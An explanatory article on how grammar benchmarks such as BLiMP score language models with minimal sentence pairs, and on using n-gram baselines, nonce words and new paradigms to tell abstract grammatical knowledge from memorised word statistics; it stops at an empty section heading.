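# Testing whether a language model's grammar scores reflect abstract knowledge: nonce words and generalisation across paradigms

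## What a grammar benchmark measures

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the words that actually come next receive higher probability. Nobody tells it what a subject or a verb is. Yet current models almost always produce grammatical text, and linguists and computer scientists have spent the past decade trying to find out what kind of knowledge makes this possible.

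The standard test of a language model's grammar is a benchmark, a set of sentences that is the same for every model and is scored as a percentage. Scores above 95% are common on some kinds of sentence. How the test works determines what we can conclude from such a score.

### Scoring one pair

A model of the usual kind works through a sentence from left to right. At each position it gives a probability for the next word, in light of the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole sentence. The products are tiny, so researchers take logarithms and add instead:

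$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

Here *s* is the sentence and *w_t* is its *t*-th word. Real models split some words into pieces, so the sum runs over those pieces. Log-probabilities are negative, and a number nearer zero means a more probable sentence.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" forms a minimal pair with "The keys to the cabinet is on the table".

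| Words | Sentence with "are" | Sentence with "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet (five words together) | −18.3 | −18.3 |
| are / is | −1.6 | −2.9 |
| on | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| the | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| table | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Whole sentence | −25.0 | −26.6 |

The model passes the pair because it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. That probability is only about one in 70 billion, but it is about five times the probability of the unacceptable sentence.

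Accuracy is the share of minimal pairs that a model passes, and guessing gives 50%. The size of the difference, 1.6 in this case, does not affect accuracy, so a pair that the model passes narrowly counts as much as one it passes by a wide margin.

### From one verb to 67 paradigms

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) started this line of work with sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". An English present-tense verb agrees with the head of its subject, here "keys", however many words stand between them. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun near the verb that differs in number from the subject. A model that followed the rule "agree with the most recent noun" would wrongly choose "is".

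Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia. One of their models was an LSTM, a neural network that reads word by word and was the dominant design before transformers. Trained only to predict the next word, it preferred the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases. A second network, trained directly to predict the verb's number, had an error rate of 4.2%, even though it saw only the common nouns before the verb.

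Most ordinary sentences are too easy to be a good test of grammar. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of the agreement cases in the Wikipedia corpus contain no attractor, and only 0.25% contain three or more. On the hardest cases, the next-word LSTM did worse than guessing. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes better-trained successors from 2018, also next-word LSTMs, that reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

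If hard sentences are rare in real text, researchers can write them. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) did this with templates. A template is a pattern such as "the" followed by a noun from one list and a verb from another, and a program fills in every combination. The templates produced about 350,000 sentence pairs testing subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items (NPIs), which are words such as "ever" that need a licensing context, typically negation. Sentences with two nouns appeared in all four combinations of singular and plural, so a model that always preferred singular verbs would score only 50%.

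The 2016 study compared two verb forms after the same opening words. That cannot work for "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here", because the sentences differ in the first word and the second becomes ungrammatical only at "ever". So Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of complete sentences, and most later benchmarks do the same.

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM got 94% of the simplest agreement pairs right ("The author laughs/laugh"). Across an object relative clause, as in "The farmer that the parents love swims", its accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 85% for people. Even on the simple pairs, accuracy varied by verb. It was 100% for "is" and "are" but 60% for "swims". Marvin and Linzen remarked that one would not expect this from a model with fully abstract syntactic representations.

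The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP; Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which most researchers now use, extends the template method to much more of English. It covers 12 phenomena, which are broad grammatical matters such as subject-verb agreement. Each phenomenon is divided into paradigms, and each paradigm is a set of 1,000 sentence pairs built to a single pattern. There are 67 paradigms, so 67,000 pairs in all. One fact of grammar can have several paradigms. For agreement between determiners and nouns, for instance, one paradigm changes the noun ("that chair/chairs") and another changes the determiner ("that/those chair").

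The rows below give the scores of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and of individual human judges on five of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 93.3% | 92.2% |
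| Argument structure (which objects a verb allows) | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| NPI licensing | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Island effects (phrases that block question formation) | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |

A program fills the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each item is labelled with its grammatical and semantic features, so the program can give each verb a suitable subject and object. Some sentences are still odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd. Twenty people judged five pairs from each paradigm. Their majority vote matched the intended answer for 96.4% of pairs, and individual judges matched it 88.6% of the time. The human score in the table is the individual figure, so most people would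 score below 100%.

GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall on BLiMP, and a model that looked only at the last few words scored 61.2%. Newer models have not scored much differently overall. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) found an average of 79.7% for seven open models, among them Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 in sizes up to 70 billion parameters. The two studies used separate code, so the two-point gap between this average and GPT-2's score means little. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, puts the mean of 134 published BLiMP results at 72%. These overall figures average very unequal scores on different parts of the benchmark, and GPT-2 already reached 99.6% on agreement between reflexive pronouns and their antecedents.

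With whole-sentence scoring, a model could pass a pair because of words that come after the critical one. In the worked example, 1.3 of the 1.6 points of difference arose at the verb and the rest at "on" and "table". Warstadt and colleagues give the example "The cats are numerous". If "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", the sentence may score higher even though the model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" directly after "cats". They compared whole-sentence scoring with two methods that stop at the critical word and found broadly similar results when averaging over many paradigms. The choice can matter for single paradigms, though. Transformer-XL, another 2019 model, did much worse on agreement when the whole sentence was scored.

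### Why two sentences and not one

A benchmark can't test grammar by checking whether a model gives a single sentence a high probability, because no threshold separates all grammatical sentences from all ungrammatical ones. Marvin and Linzen mention the mathematical reason in a footnote. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so at most a billion sentences can be that probable or more. The number of grammatical sentences is unlimited, so all but at most a billion of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one.

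The practical reasons are length, word frequency and meaning. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, and that number is smaller for rare words, whereas people's judgments of a sentence are largely unaffected by length or word frequency. The best-known correction, SLOR, takes the log-probability of the sentence, subtracts the log-probability its words would have if they occurred independently at their usual frequencies, and divides by length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that SLOR corrects too much, and that the right amount differs from model to model. Fitting the size of each correction to human ratings raised the correlation with those ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR. Larger models needed less correction for frequency, but every model needed some.

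Matched pairs need no formula to adjust for sentence length and word frequency, because both sentences have the same length and nearly the same words. White and Arase found direct evidence that this works when they rebuilt all of BLiMP with words of different frequency. From the most common to the rarest vocabulary, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58, more than a tenfold drop in probability per word, but accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

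Meaning is harder to hold equal, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, worked out a theory of when a pair does so. They suppose that a speaker first has a message *m* in mind and then puts it into words, either according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a sentence is then a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

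$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Errors happen in steps, each with a small probability ε, and at each step there are *K* different errors to make. An ungrammatical sentence is thus usually a near miss of some grammatical one. To get from here to minimal pairs, the theory needs six assumptions:

1. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and each grammatical sentence expresses exactly one message.
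2. Speakers realise most messages grammatically.
3. The chance of an error varies little from message to message, compared with how much the messages themselves vary in probability.
4. The sentences under test do not sit in a crowd of near neighbours with far more probable messages.
5. Messages many errors away are not so much more probable that they outweigh the rarity of multiple errors.
6. From one minimal pair to the next, the intended message stands in roughly the same proportion to the other messages one error away from the faulty sentence.

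Under these assumptions, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence is approximately log *P*(*m*), and that of its ungrammatical partner is approximately log *P*(*m*) + log ε + log *A*, where *A* is the proportion in assumption 6 (neighbouring messages over intended message) divided by *K*. When one is subtracted from the other, log *P*(*m*) cancels. The difference therefore depends on ε and *A*, and it favours the grammatical sentence as long as ε times *A* is less than 1.

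A toy example from Hu and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". The faulty sentence is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and people talk about one moon far more often than about several. *A* is therefore large enough to reverse the expected ranking, and a test made of such pairs would underrate the model. The first assumption is false of everyday language, where sentences are ambiguous and paraphrases are common. Hu and colleagues treat it as a simplification and count the choice of wording as part of the message.

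They tested the theory on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs less close in meaning. Differences in probability within a pair also correlated with differences in human ratings. This correlation, too, was weaker for English pairs less close in meaning, but the small Chinese set of 213 pairs showed no clear sign of this. They then compared all the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without pairing them. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, neither GPT-2 nor the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got above 0.75, with or without corrections for length and frequency, although the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the pairs. *Implicit Representations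 of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reports that log-probability does not reliably separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Some linguists, among them Evelina Leivada, object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from a person. Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the system under test, and that their theory predicts overlap between the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences even for a model that has learned the grammar. This explains how a model can be sensitive to grammar and still fail to sort single sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, but it doesn't explain where the sensitivity comes from. A model that had only stored which nouns go with which verbs would also give the ungrammatical sentence in a pair a lower probability.

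### From passing a paradigm to having a concept

Researchers routinely draw conclusions that go beyond the comparison itself. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states that a model that prefers the well-formed sentence "is credited with knowing the rule". This practice has spread with the benchmark format, and one benchmark, MultiBLiMP, now covers agreement in 101 languages.

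A score of 95% on agreement across a relative clause is not enough to conclude that a model has the concept of a singular subject. The test sentences use known words, many of which appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, so the result may not hold for other words, including new ones. The score also does not show how the errors are distributed. In a paradigm of 1,000 pairs, the 50 failures could be scattered at random, or they could be every pair with the verb "swims".

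We also need a reason to think that the model used the relation between subject and verb. Templates are regular, so a model can get the same score by relying on any accidental pattern that coincides with the right answer. In Marvin and Linzen's NPI pairs, one sentence began with "no" and the other with "most", so the two differed in the frequency of their word sequences as well as in grammar. This made the LSTM's 40% on the simple version hard to interpret as evidence for or against grammatical knowledge.

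Finally, a model that has learned a concept should apply it wherever the grammar requires it. Warstadt and colleagues warn about this using the example of questions with "who" or "what", which must leave a gap later in the sentence where the missing phrase would stand. All their models more or less succeeded when the faulty sentence was missing a required gap, and failed when it had a gap where none belonged. A reader who saw only the successful paradigms might well have concluded that the models had learned how question words and gaps go together. For agreement, they thought it unlikely that GPT-2 could reach human scores without some concept of number that abstracts away from particular words, but they could not rule it out, and they suggested testing the model on invented words.

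## Rival explanations of a high score

A test with invented words is informative only if the possible explanations of a high score predict different results on it, so researchers need to write those explanations down first. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) describes three learners that might explain BERT's answers on subject-verb agreement. BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it.

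An idealised symbolic learner sorts every noun and verb into singular or plural and then applies the agreement rule. It treats common and rare words alike. It never sorts a word wrongly or misidentifies the subject, so it makes no errors, though nobody expects a real system to do this well.

An item-specific learner stores how often words have occurred together and has no category "singular". It chooses "bark" after "dogs" because "dogs" often appears in the same sentence as "bark" and seldom with "barks". It has no stored count for a noun and a verb that have never occurred together.

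A symbolic learner with noisy observations has the categories and the rule but sometimes gets a word or the structure of a sentence wrong. If it has wrongly recorded "run" as a singular verb form, it will apply the rule correctly and produce "the dog run".

Another explanation is a surface heuristic, such as "agree with the most recent noun". A model that follows this heuristic must still know which nouns are plural, so the heuristic extends to new words just as well as the real rule does. It fails only on sentences with attractors.

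Wei and colleagues stated the table's predictions for word frequency and unseen pairs, and the other entries follow from the definitions. The entries for nonce words assume that the context or the ending shows whether the word is singular or plural.

| Test material | Item-specific learning | Surface heuristic | Abstraction with noise | Idealised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words | High | High where the shortcut works | High | 100% |
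| Rare words | Low | Slightly lower than for frequent words | Lower than for frequent words | 100% |
| Unseen pairs of known words | About 50% | High where the shortcut works | Nearly as high as for seen pairs | 100% |
| Nonce words | About 50% | High where the shortcut works | Above 50%, higher with clearer clues to number | 100% |
| New paradigms, same words | High for stored pairs | Below 50% where the shortcut misleads | High, with errors on the same words as before | 100% |
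| Withheld constructions | High for stored pairs | Below 50% where the shortcut misleads | Above 50%, lower where the subject is hard to find | 100% |

All four explanations predict a high score on frequent words in a paradigm where the heuristic works. Nonce words rule out item-specific learning but not the heuristic. Testing the same words in a new paradigm can reveal reliance on the heuristic, but it does little to detect a model that has memorised the pairing of "dogs" with "bark". Ruling out both explanations requires testing nonce words in a new paradigm.

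### Why noise looks like memorisation

The noisy learner and the item-specific learner both do worse on rare words. The item-specific learner has too few stored examples of the word combination, while the noisy learner has had too few examples of the word to learn its number reliably. Unseen pairs should distinguish the two learners if both words are common, but a pair that never occurs in billions of words of text usually contains at least one rare word, which makes the noisy learner do worse too.

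BERT handled unseen subject-verb pairs far better than a lookup table would, but it made more errors on rarer verbs, so Wei and colleagues favoured the noisy-learner explanation. They also derived a stricter prediction from it. If the model has learned the rule correctly, every agreement error must come from a mistake about the number of the subject or the verb. A model that gets the subject's number wrong in 4% of cases and the verb's in 6% should therefore make agreement errors in at most 10%, whereas an item-specific learner could exceed that limit.

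To estimate these mistakes, Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the number of the subject and the verb from BERT's internal states. The prediction roughly held when they varied how often BERT had seen a verb. It failed when one form of a verb was much more common than the other, as "combat" is more common than "combats". BERT then tended to choose the common form even though the classifier could recover the right number. Either BERT had the rule and a preference for common words overrode it, or it had no rule for such verbs. Wei and colleagues did not decide between these two possibilities. They judged the noisy learner the best of the three explanations, though it does not explain some item-specific behaviour.

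The noisy-learner explanation can fit almost any pattern of errors if "noise" includes misjudged words, misread sentences and a preference for common forms. It is testable only when researchers measure the noise separately from the agreement errors, as they did with the classifiers.

Conversely, a model that only memorises can look abstract. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined 450 training snapshots of a small GPT-2, comparing its next-word predictions for verbs of giving ("give", "sell") and verbs of motion ("go", "walk") in phrases that end in "to the". The predictions for the two classes moved apart about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. With two other classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes started together. In a simple model based on word counts, individual verbs diverged first. Jian and Manning concluded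 that GPT-2 learns abstractions before it learns facts about particular words.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same measurements to simulated learners that could only memorise. The learners had no representation of a class, and their predictions for each verb came only from observations of that verb. When the learners reacted strongly to every observation, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes in at least 98% of runs. When they reacted weakly, the classes separated first in 70% of runs, and in 85% when the researchers removed all random variation.

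Simulated learners that only memorise can separate verb classes before they distinguish verbs within a class, for two reasons. Verbs of one class share many of their typical neighbours, so the record of each verb already contains the profile of its class. The test for separating classes is also less strict. Classes need only be further apart than the verbs within them, however small the distances, whereas differences within a class count only above a fixed size. The order of learning thus reflects how strongly a learner reacts to single observations. GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, as Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, but the order doesn't prove it. Their simulated memorisers would fail on any verb they had never observed, so a nonce-word test would distinguish them from learners with abstract knowledge.

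Considering only two explanations is also risky. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) compared memorisation and rule encoding as explanations for how models choose German definite articles, which depend on the noun's gender and case. They changed a model's internal numbers to make it prefer, say, "die" to "der" for one combination of gender and case. If the model followed a strict rule, its other choices should have stayed the same. In six models, the changes often affected unrelated combinations, and Drechsel and colleagues concluded that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

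However, German has only six article forms for twelve combinations of gender and case. "Der" is used for the masculine nominative and also for the feminine dative and genitive. A change that makes "der" more likely could therefore affect other combinations even in a model that has the categories and applies them with noise. The experiment is good evidence against an idealised rule but does not distinguish between the remaining explanations.

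### The objection to rules

So far the idealised rule has stood for perfect grammar. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, reject that standard. Their argument has five steps:

1. Common tests of language models assume that a language consists of rules. A rule has open places, or variables, that any word of the right category can fill. The word's frequency, its similarity to other words and the context make no difference.
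2. People's generalisations are not like this. English speakers say "She told them something" but hardly "She proclaimed them something", and "calmer" but not "benter". A rule that covered all verbs or all adjectives would allow too much.
3. People's judgements come in degrees. When one researcher collected ratings for textbook example sentences, which linguists label simply as good or bad, people gave intermediate ratings in a systematic way. Laypeople's judgements of some complex sentences also depend more on the particular words than linguists' judgements do.
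4. A better description of a language is a large network of constructions. A construction is a learned pairing of a form with a function. It can be a word, an idiom, or a pattern with open slots such as "X is the new Y". Slots restrict what can fill them in many ways, and speakers know familiar instances ("50 is the new 40") alongside the general pattern.
5. A model that departs from an exception-free rule may therefore be doing what people do. Researchers should ask how far, and by what means, it generalises in a human way.

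The evidence for the second and third steps is good, and it has already changed one result. In a 2023 study, models agreed poorly with fixed labels of right and wrong. In a later analysis, the models' probabilities had a strong positive correlation with people's graded ratings of the same sentences.

The examples mostly concern meaning and word choice, though, and the argument is weaker for agreement. English agreement varies in some cases, such as "the committee has/have", but no speaker of standard English finds "The author laugh" half acceptable because the verb is unusual. Weissweiler and colleagues accept constructions that work like rules as a limiting case, and agreement is a natural candidate.

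Their conclusion also applies only to departures that people share. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did badly on "swims". If people have no trouble with that verb, the LSTM has a defect whether grammar consists of rules or of constructions.

### The case for rules

Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 language-technology researchers in which 39% held that a system needs explicit symbolic rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument for this position in 1988, writing about the neural networks of their day. It starts from systematicity, the fact that some abilities come together. For example, anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John". A system that represents the first sentence as a relation between two terms has everything it needs for the second. A neural network has no such parts by default, so it could in principle handle one sentence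 and fail on the other.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes the argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot match people's systematic behaviour, or they can match it by implementing a symbolic system, in which case that system explains the behaviour. The prediction that networks would fail has held up poorly for grammar. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, a review by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), reports that models handle agreement even in nonsense sentences, where stored word combinations help little.

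Even a perfect score does not show what produced it, because a lookup table could achieve it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has four sentences, which we can write as aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who memorised the list would never make a mistake. But if every speaker has exactly these four sentences and never only three, the list does not explain why, whereas an analysis into two terms and a relation does. The systematicity that interested Fodor and Pylyshyn is a property of whatever produces the score.

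Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested the behaviour of a small neural network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network learned miniature languages in which invented words stood for coloured discs or for operations such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas gave it 100 new test strings from the same miniature grammar and swapped around which word meant which colour. It was right on 51 of the strings under every assignment, and wrong on 25 under every assignment. On one type of string, its accuracy was 62% when it had to generalise to green and 16% when it had to generalise to yellow.

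A rule would apply whatever the colour, so this is strong evidence that the network had not learned one. We can infer little from it about large models trained on ordinary text. Goodale and Mascarenhas also did not test people on the new strings, though they doubt that people would make the same errors.

Marcus argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) that the popular networks of the time could not extend universal patterns beyond the range of their training examples. One such pattern is that any name that can be the subject of a sentence can also be an object. Another is conditional inference, since people told "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. Nonce-word tests follow the same reasoning, that a rule with a variable in it should apply equally to new and familiar items.

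In the 1999 account that Weissweiler and colleagues cite, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that words are sensitive to frequency, similarity and context, while rules are not. A speaker remembers "went" as a word but can form "walked" by rule. Frequency effects in a model are therefore not evidence against a rule, provided that they come from the model's knowledge of words. This is close to Wei and colleagues' noisy learner. A defender of constructions could accept the same data and say that the model has learned a fairly abstract construction. The two explanations can be tested against each other only where they predict different errors.

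### Abstraction by degree

Mahowald and colleagues define an abstraction as a representation, such as "noun" or "subject", that goes beyond storing the input and allows generalisation. They add that people also memorise, and that the degree of abstraction is disputed for both people and models.

Measurements inside models also favour degrees. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split a model's average internal representation of a word used in a certain class, such as "walk" as a verb, into four parts:

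$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here μ is the average over all words and classes, α is what "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb share, β is what verbs share, and γ is whatever belongs only to "walk" as a verb. If models used only words and categories, γ would be zero. Houghton and colleagues found a nonzero γ in all six language models they examined, and it grew from the earlier to the later layers.

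Small networks of the usual non-linear kind developed a tiny γ part in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, even when they were trained on artificial languages in which γ played no role. In those languages, a word's behaviour followed entirely from the word and its class. Item-specific traces can therefore appear in a model even when the pattern it has learned is perfectly regular, so finding them does not show that the abstraction is missing.

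A workable definition is that knowledge of a grammatical pattern is more abstract the further it extends to new words and new constructions, and the less it loses on the way. The loss can be measured by comparing how far accuracy rises above guessing on new and on familiar material:

$$T = \frac{A_{\text{new}} - 50}{A_{\text{familiar}} - 50}$$

A model that scores 95% on familiar words and 86% on nonce words has a T of (86 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.8. An idealised rule gives 1 everywhere, and a lookup table gives about 0 on nonce words. The shortcut "agree with the most recent noun" gives a T near 1 on nonce words but a negative T on sentences with attractors. Researchers therefore need separate values of T for new words, new constructions and both together. The ratio is also unreliable when the score on familiar material is itself near 50%.

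If a model has a rule and noisy knowledge of words, T should return to 1 once we leave out the items where the model misidentifies a word's number or the subject. BERT's preference for the more common verb form is already evidence against this, because the errors remained where the number was recoverable. If a model has constructions like those of people, T should fall gradually as the new material becomes less similar to the familiar material, and people's T should fall on the same items. Defenders of constructions can explain a T of 1 for agreement alone by treating agreement as the limiting case, but a T of 1 across most of the grammar would be a problem for their view.

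## Checking whether simple word statistics can pass the test

A model can pass some grammar tests without knowing any grammar. "Not ever" is a far more common phrase than "really ever", so a program that only counts phrases will score "Those banks had not ever lied" higher than "Those banks had really ever lied". To find out which test pairs a model can pass this way, researchers run the same benchmark on an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it.

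A 5-gram model looks four words back. To train it, a program counts every sequence of up to five words in a large body of text. The probability of the next word is then, roughly, a ratio of two counts:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-4} \ldots w_{t-1}) \approx \frac{\text{count}(w_{t-4} \ldots w_t)}{\text{count}(w_{t-4} \ldots w_{t-1})}$$

Most five-word sequences never occur in the training text, so the model falls back on counts of shorter ones. After "The keys to the cabinet", its window still includes "keys". But few texts contain "keys to the cabinet" followed by a verb, so the prediction depends mainly on which words usually follow "the cabinet", and "is" follows it more often than "are". The model has no categories such as "noun" or "plural" that would let it learn from similar phrases.

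### The check, step by step

1. Train an n-gram model, if possible on the same text as the neural model under test.
2. Score both sentences of every pair with it, just as for the neural model.
3. Split the pairs. A pair is n-gram solvable if the n-gram model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and unsolvable if it does not.
4. Report the neural model's accuracy on the two groups separately.

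Suppose that two thirds of the pairs in a benchmark are solvable. A model that knows only n-gram statistics passes all of these, and if it guesses on the rest, it passes half of them:

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50\% \approx 83\%$$

On this benchmark, a score of 83% is not evidence that a model has learned grammar. A model that scores 90% must have passed at least 70% of the pairs that simple word statistics can't solve, and one that scores 95% must have passed at least 85% of them. A five-point difference in overall score can therefore reflect a fifteen-point difference on those pairs.

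The 83% probably slightly overestimates what word statistics can achieve. An n-gram model with no useful counts for a pair still scores one of the two sentences higher, and about half the time it is the right one. The model therefore got some of the "solvable" pairs right by chance, and another model without grammar would get some of those wrong.

### What a 5-gram model does on BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 3.1 billion words and tested it on BLiMP. The third column below adds half of the pairs that the model failed, as in the worked example.

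| Phenomenon | 5-gram model | 5-gram knowledge plus guessing | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | 47.9% | 74% | 99.6% |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 70.0% | 85% | 93.3% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3% | 80% | 89.0% |
| NPI licensing | 45.5% | 73% | 78.9% |
| Argument structure | 71.9% | 86% | 78.3% |
| Island effects | 57.2% | 79% | 70.6% |
| All of BLiMP | 61.2% | 81% | 81.5% |

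Warstadt and colleagues rightly concluded from the 61.2% that local word statistics alone probably cannot solve BLiMP. However, GPT-2's overall score is only about one point above what those statistics plus guessing would give. Such a model could not come close to GPT-2's score for reflexive pronouns. It could reach the scores for argument structure and islands, so those scores alone are weak evidence of grammatical knowledge.

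Phenomenon averages hide large differences between paradigms. The 5-gram model passed 93% of pairs like "Those banks had not/really ever lied" and 1% of pairs like "Should Monica ever grin?" and "Monica should ever grin". GPT-2 scored 89% on the first paradigm and 67% on the second. The 67% is better evidence of grammatical knowledge, because an n-gram model can solve almost none of those pairs.

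Adding a word that doesn't affect the grammar can also expose reliance on local statistics. For example, "Ron saw that man/men" becomes "Ron saw that nice man/men". Across the determiner-noun paradigms, an added adjective lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, to little better than guessing. The neural models lost only three to five points.

### Rules that refer only to word order

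Simple rules about word order are another kind of shortcut besides n-gram models. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, argued that template-made benchmarks have so little variety that many such rules can pass them. Their main example is subject-verb agreement in BLiMP. In four of the six agreement paradigms, the subject is right next to the verb, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla". The other two put an attractor between subject and verb ("The sisters who met Cheryl bake/bakes"), but the subject is always the leftmost noun, so the rule "agree with the first noun" works every time.

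The 5-gram model of Warstadt and colleagues did only slightly worse than the neural models in the four adjacent paradigms, and far worse than guessing in the two with attractors. Passing the attractor pairs therefore shows that a neural model has learned some long-distance pattern, though perhaps only "agree with the first noun". Passing the adjacent pairs doesn't show even that, and they make up two thirds of the phenomenon's score.

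Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then compared n-gram models with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on about five million words of transcribed speech to children. They trained two 5-gram models on the same transcripts, one counting sequences of words and the other counting sequences of word classes, such as "determiner, noun, verb". They tested the models on BLiMP and Zorro, a similar benchmark with a simpler vocabulary and 23 paradigms.

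| Benchmark | BabyBERTa | 5-gram, words | 5-gram, word classes | Paradigms where a 5-gram model beat BabyBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 23 of 67 |
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 11 of 23 |

The paper gives two different counts of the BLiMP paradigms in which a 5-gram model scored higher, 21 in the text and 23 in the summary table. Its detailed listing leaves out two paradigms and still contains 22 of these, so 21 cannot be right. A more important error is that the text gives the word-based 5-gram model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score. The paper compares this figure with the larger 5-gram model's score of about 60% on BLiMP to argue that Zorro is the much easier benchmark. The word-based model's correct score is 63.4%, which almost eliminates the difference.

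A 5-gram model can also beat BabyBERTa without solving a paradigm, since BabyBERTa itself was not far above guessing on BLiMP. In one NPI paradigm, for example, the 5-gram model scored 56% and BabyBERTa 27%. In the detailed listing, a 5-gram model exceeded 90% in only six BLiMP paradigms.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also report a score that counts a pair as correct if either of the two 5-gram models got it right, which was 83.4% on Zorro and 68.3% on BLiMP. They take these high figures as a sign that surface properties are often enough. But two independent random guesses would score 75% on this measure, so the Zorro figure is only modestly above chance and the BLiMP figure is below it.

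Their results show how much solvability depends on the training text. On the same pairs from the four adjacent agreement paradigms, the word-based model trained on speech to children scored between 33% and 51%, while the one trained on 3.1 billion words came close to the neural models. Calling a pair unsolvable therefore means only that a particular n-gram model, trained on a particular text, failed it.

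Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote a simple rule by hand for each paradigm, which required no training. These rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, where GPT-2 scored 81.5%. One Zorro paradigm can be solved by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the*. One agreement paradigm in BLiMP can be solved by choosing the sentence with an odd number of words ending in "s". This works because "The boy laughs" and "The boys laugh" each have one such word, whereas "The boys laughs" has two and "The boy laugh" has none.

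These rules prove that the templates contain unintended regularities, but a language model is unlikely to have learned the rules themselves, because people wrote them after seeing which sentence was correct. A model trained on ordinary text isn't given the answers, and nothing in that text would teach it to rely on "the" in third-last position. It is much more likely to learn such rules if someone trains it on part of a benchmark and tests it on the rest. A model could easily learn "agree with the first noun" from ordinary text, though, since that rule gives the right verb in most English sentences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did not test that rule, and the ones they list for the two attractor paradigms score only 50% to 55%. They consider sentences from linguistics publications that people have rated individually a better test.

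### Polarity items in 33 languages

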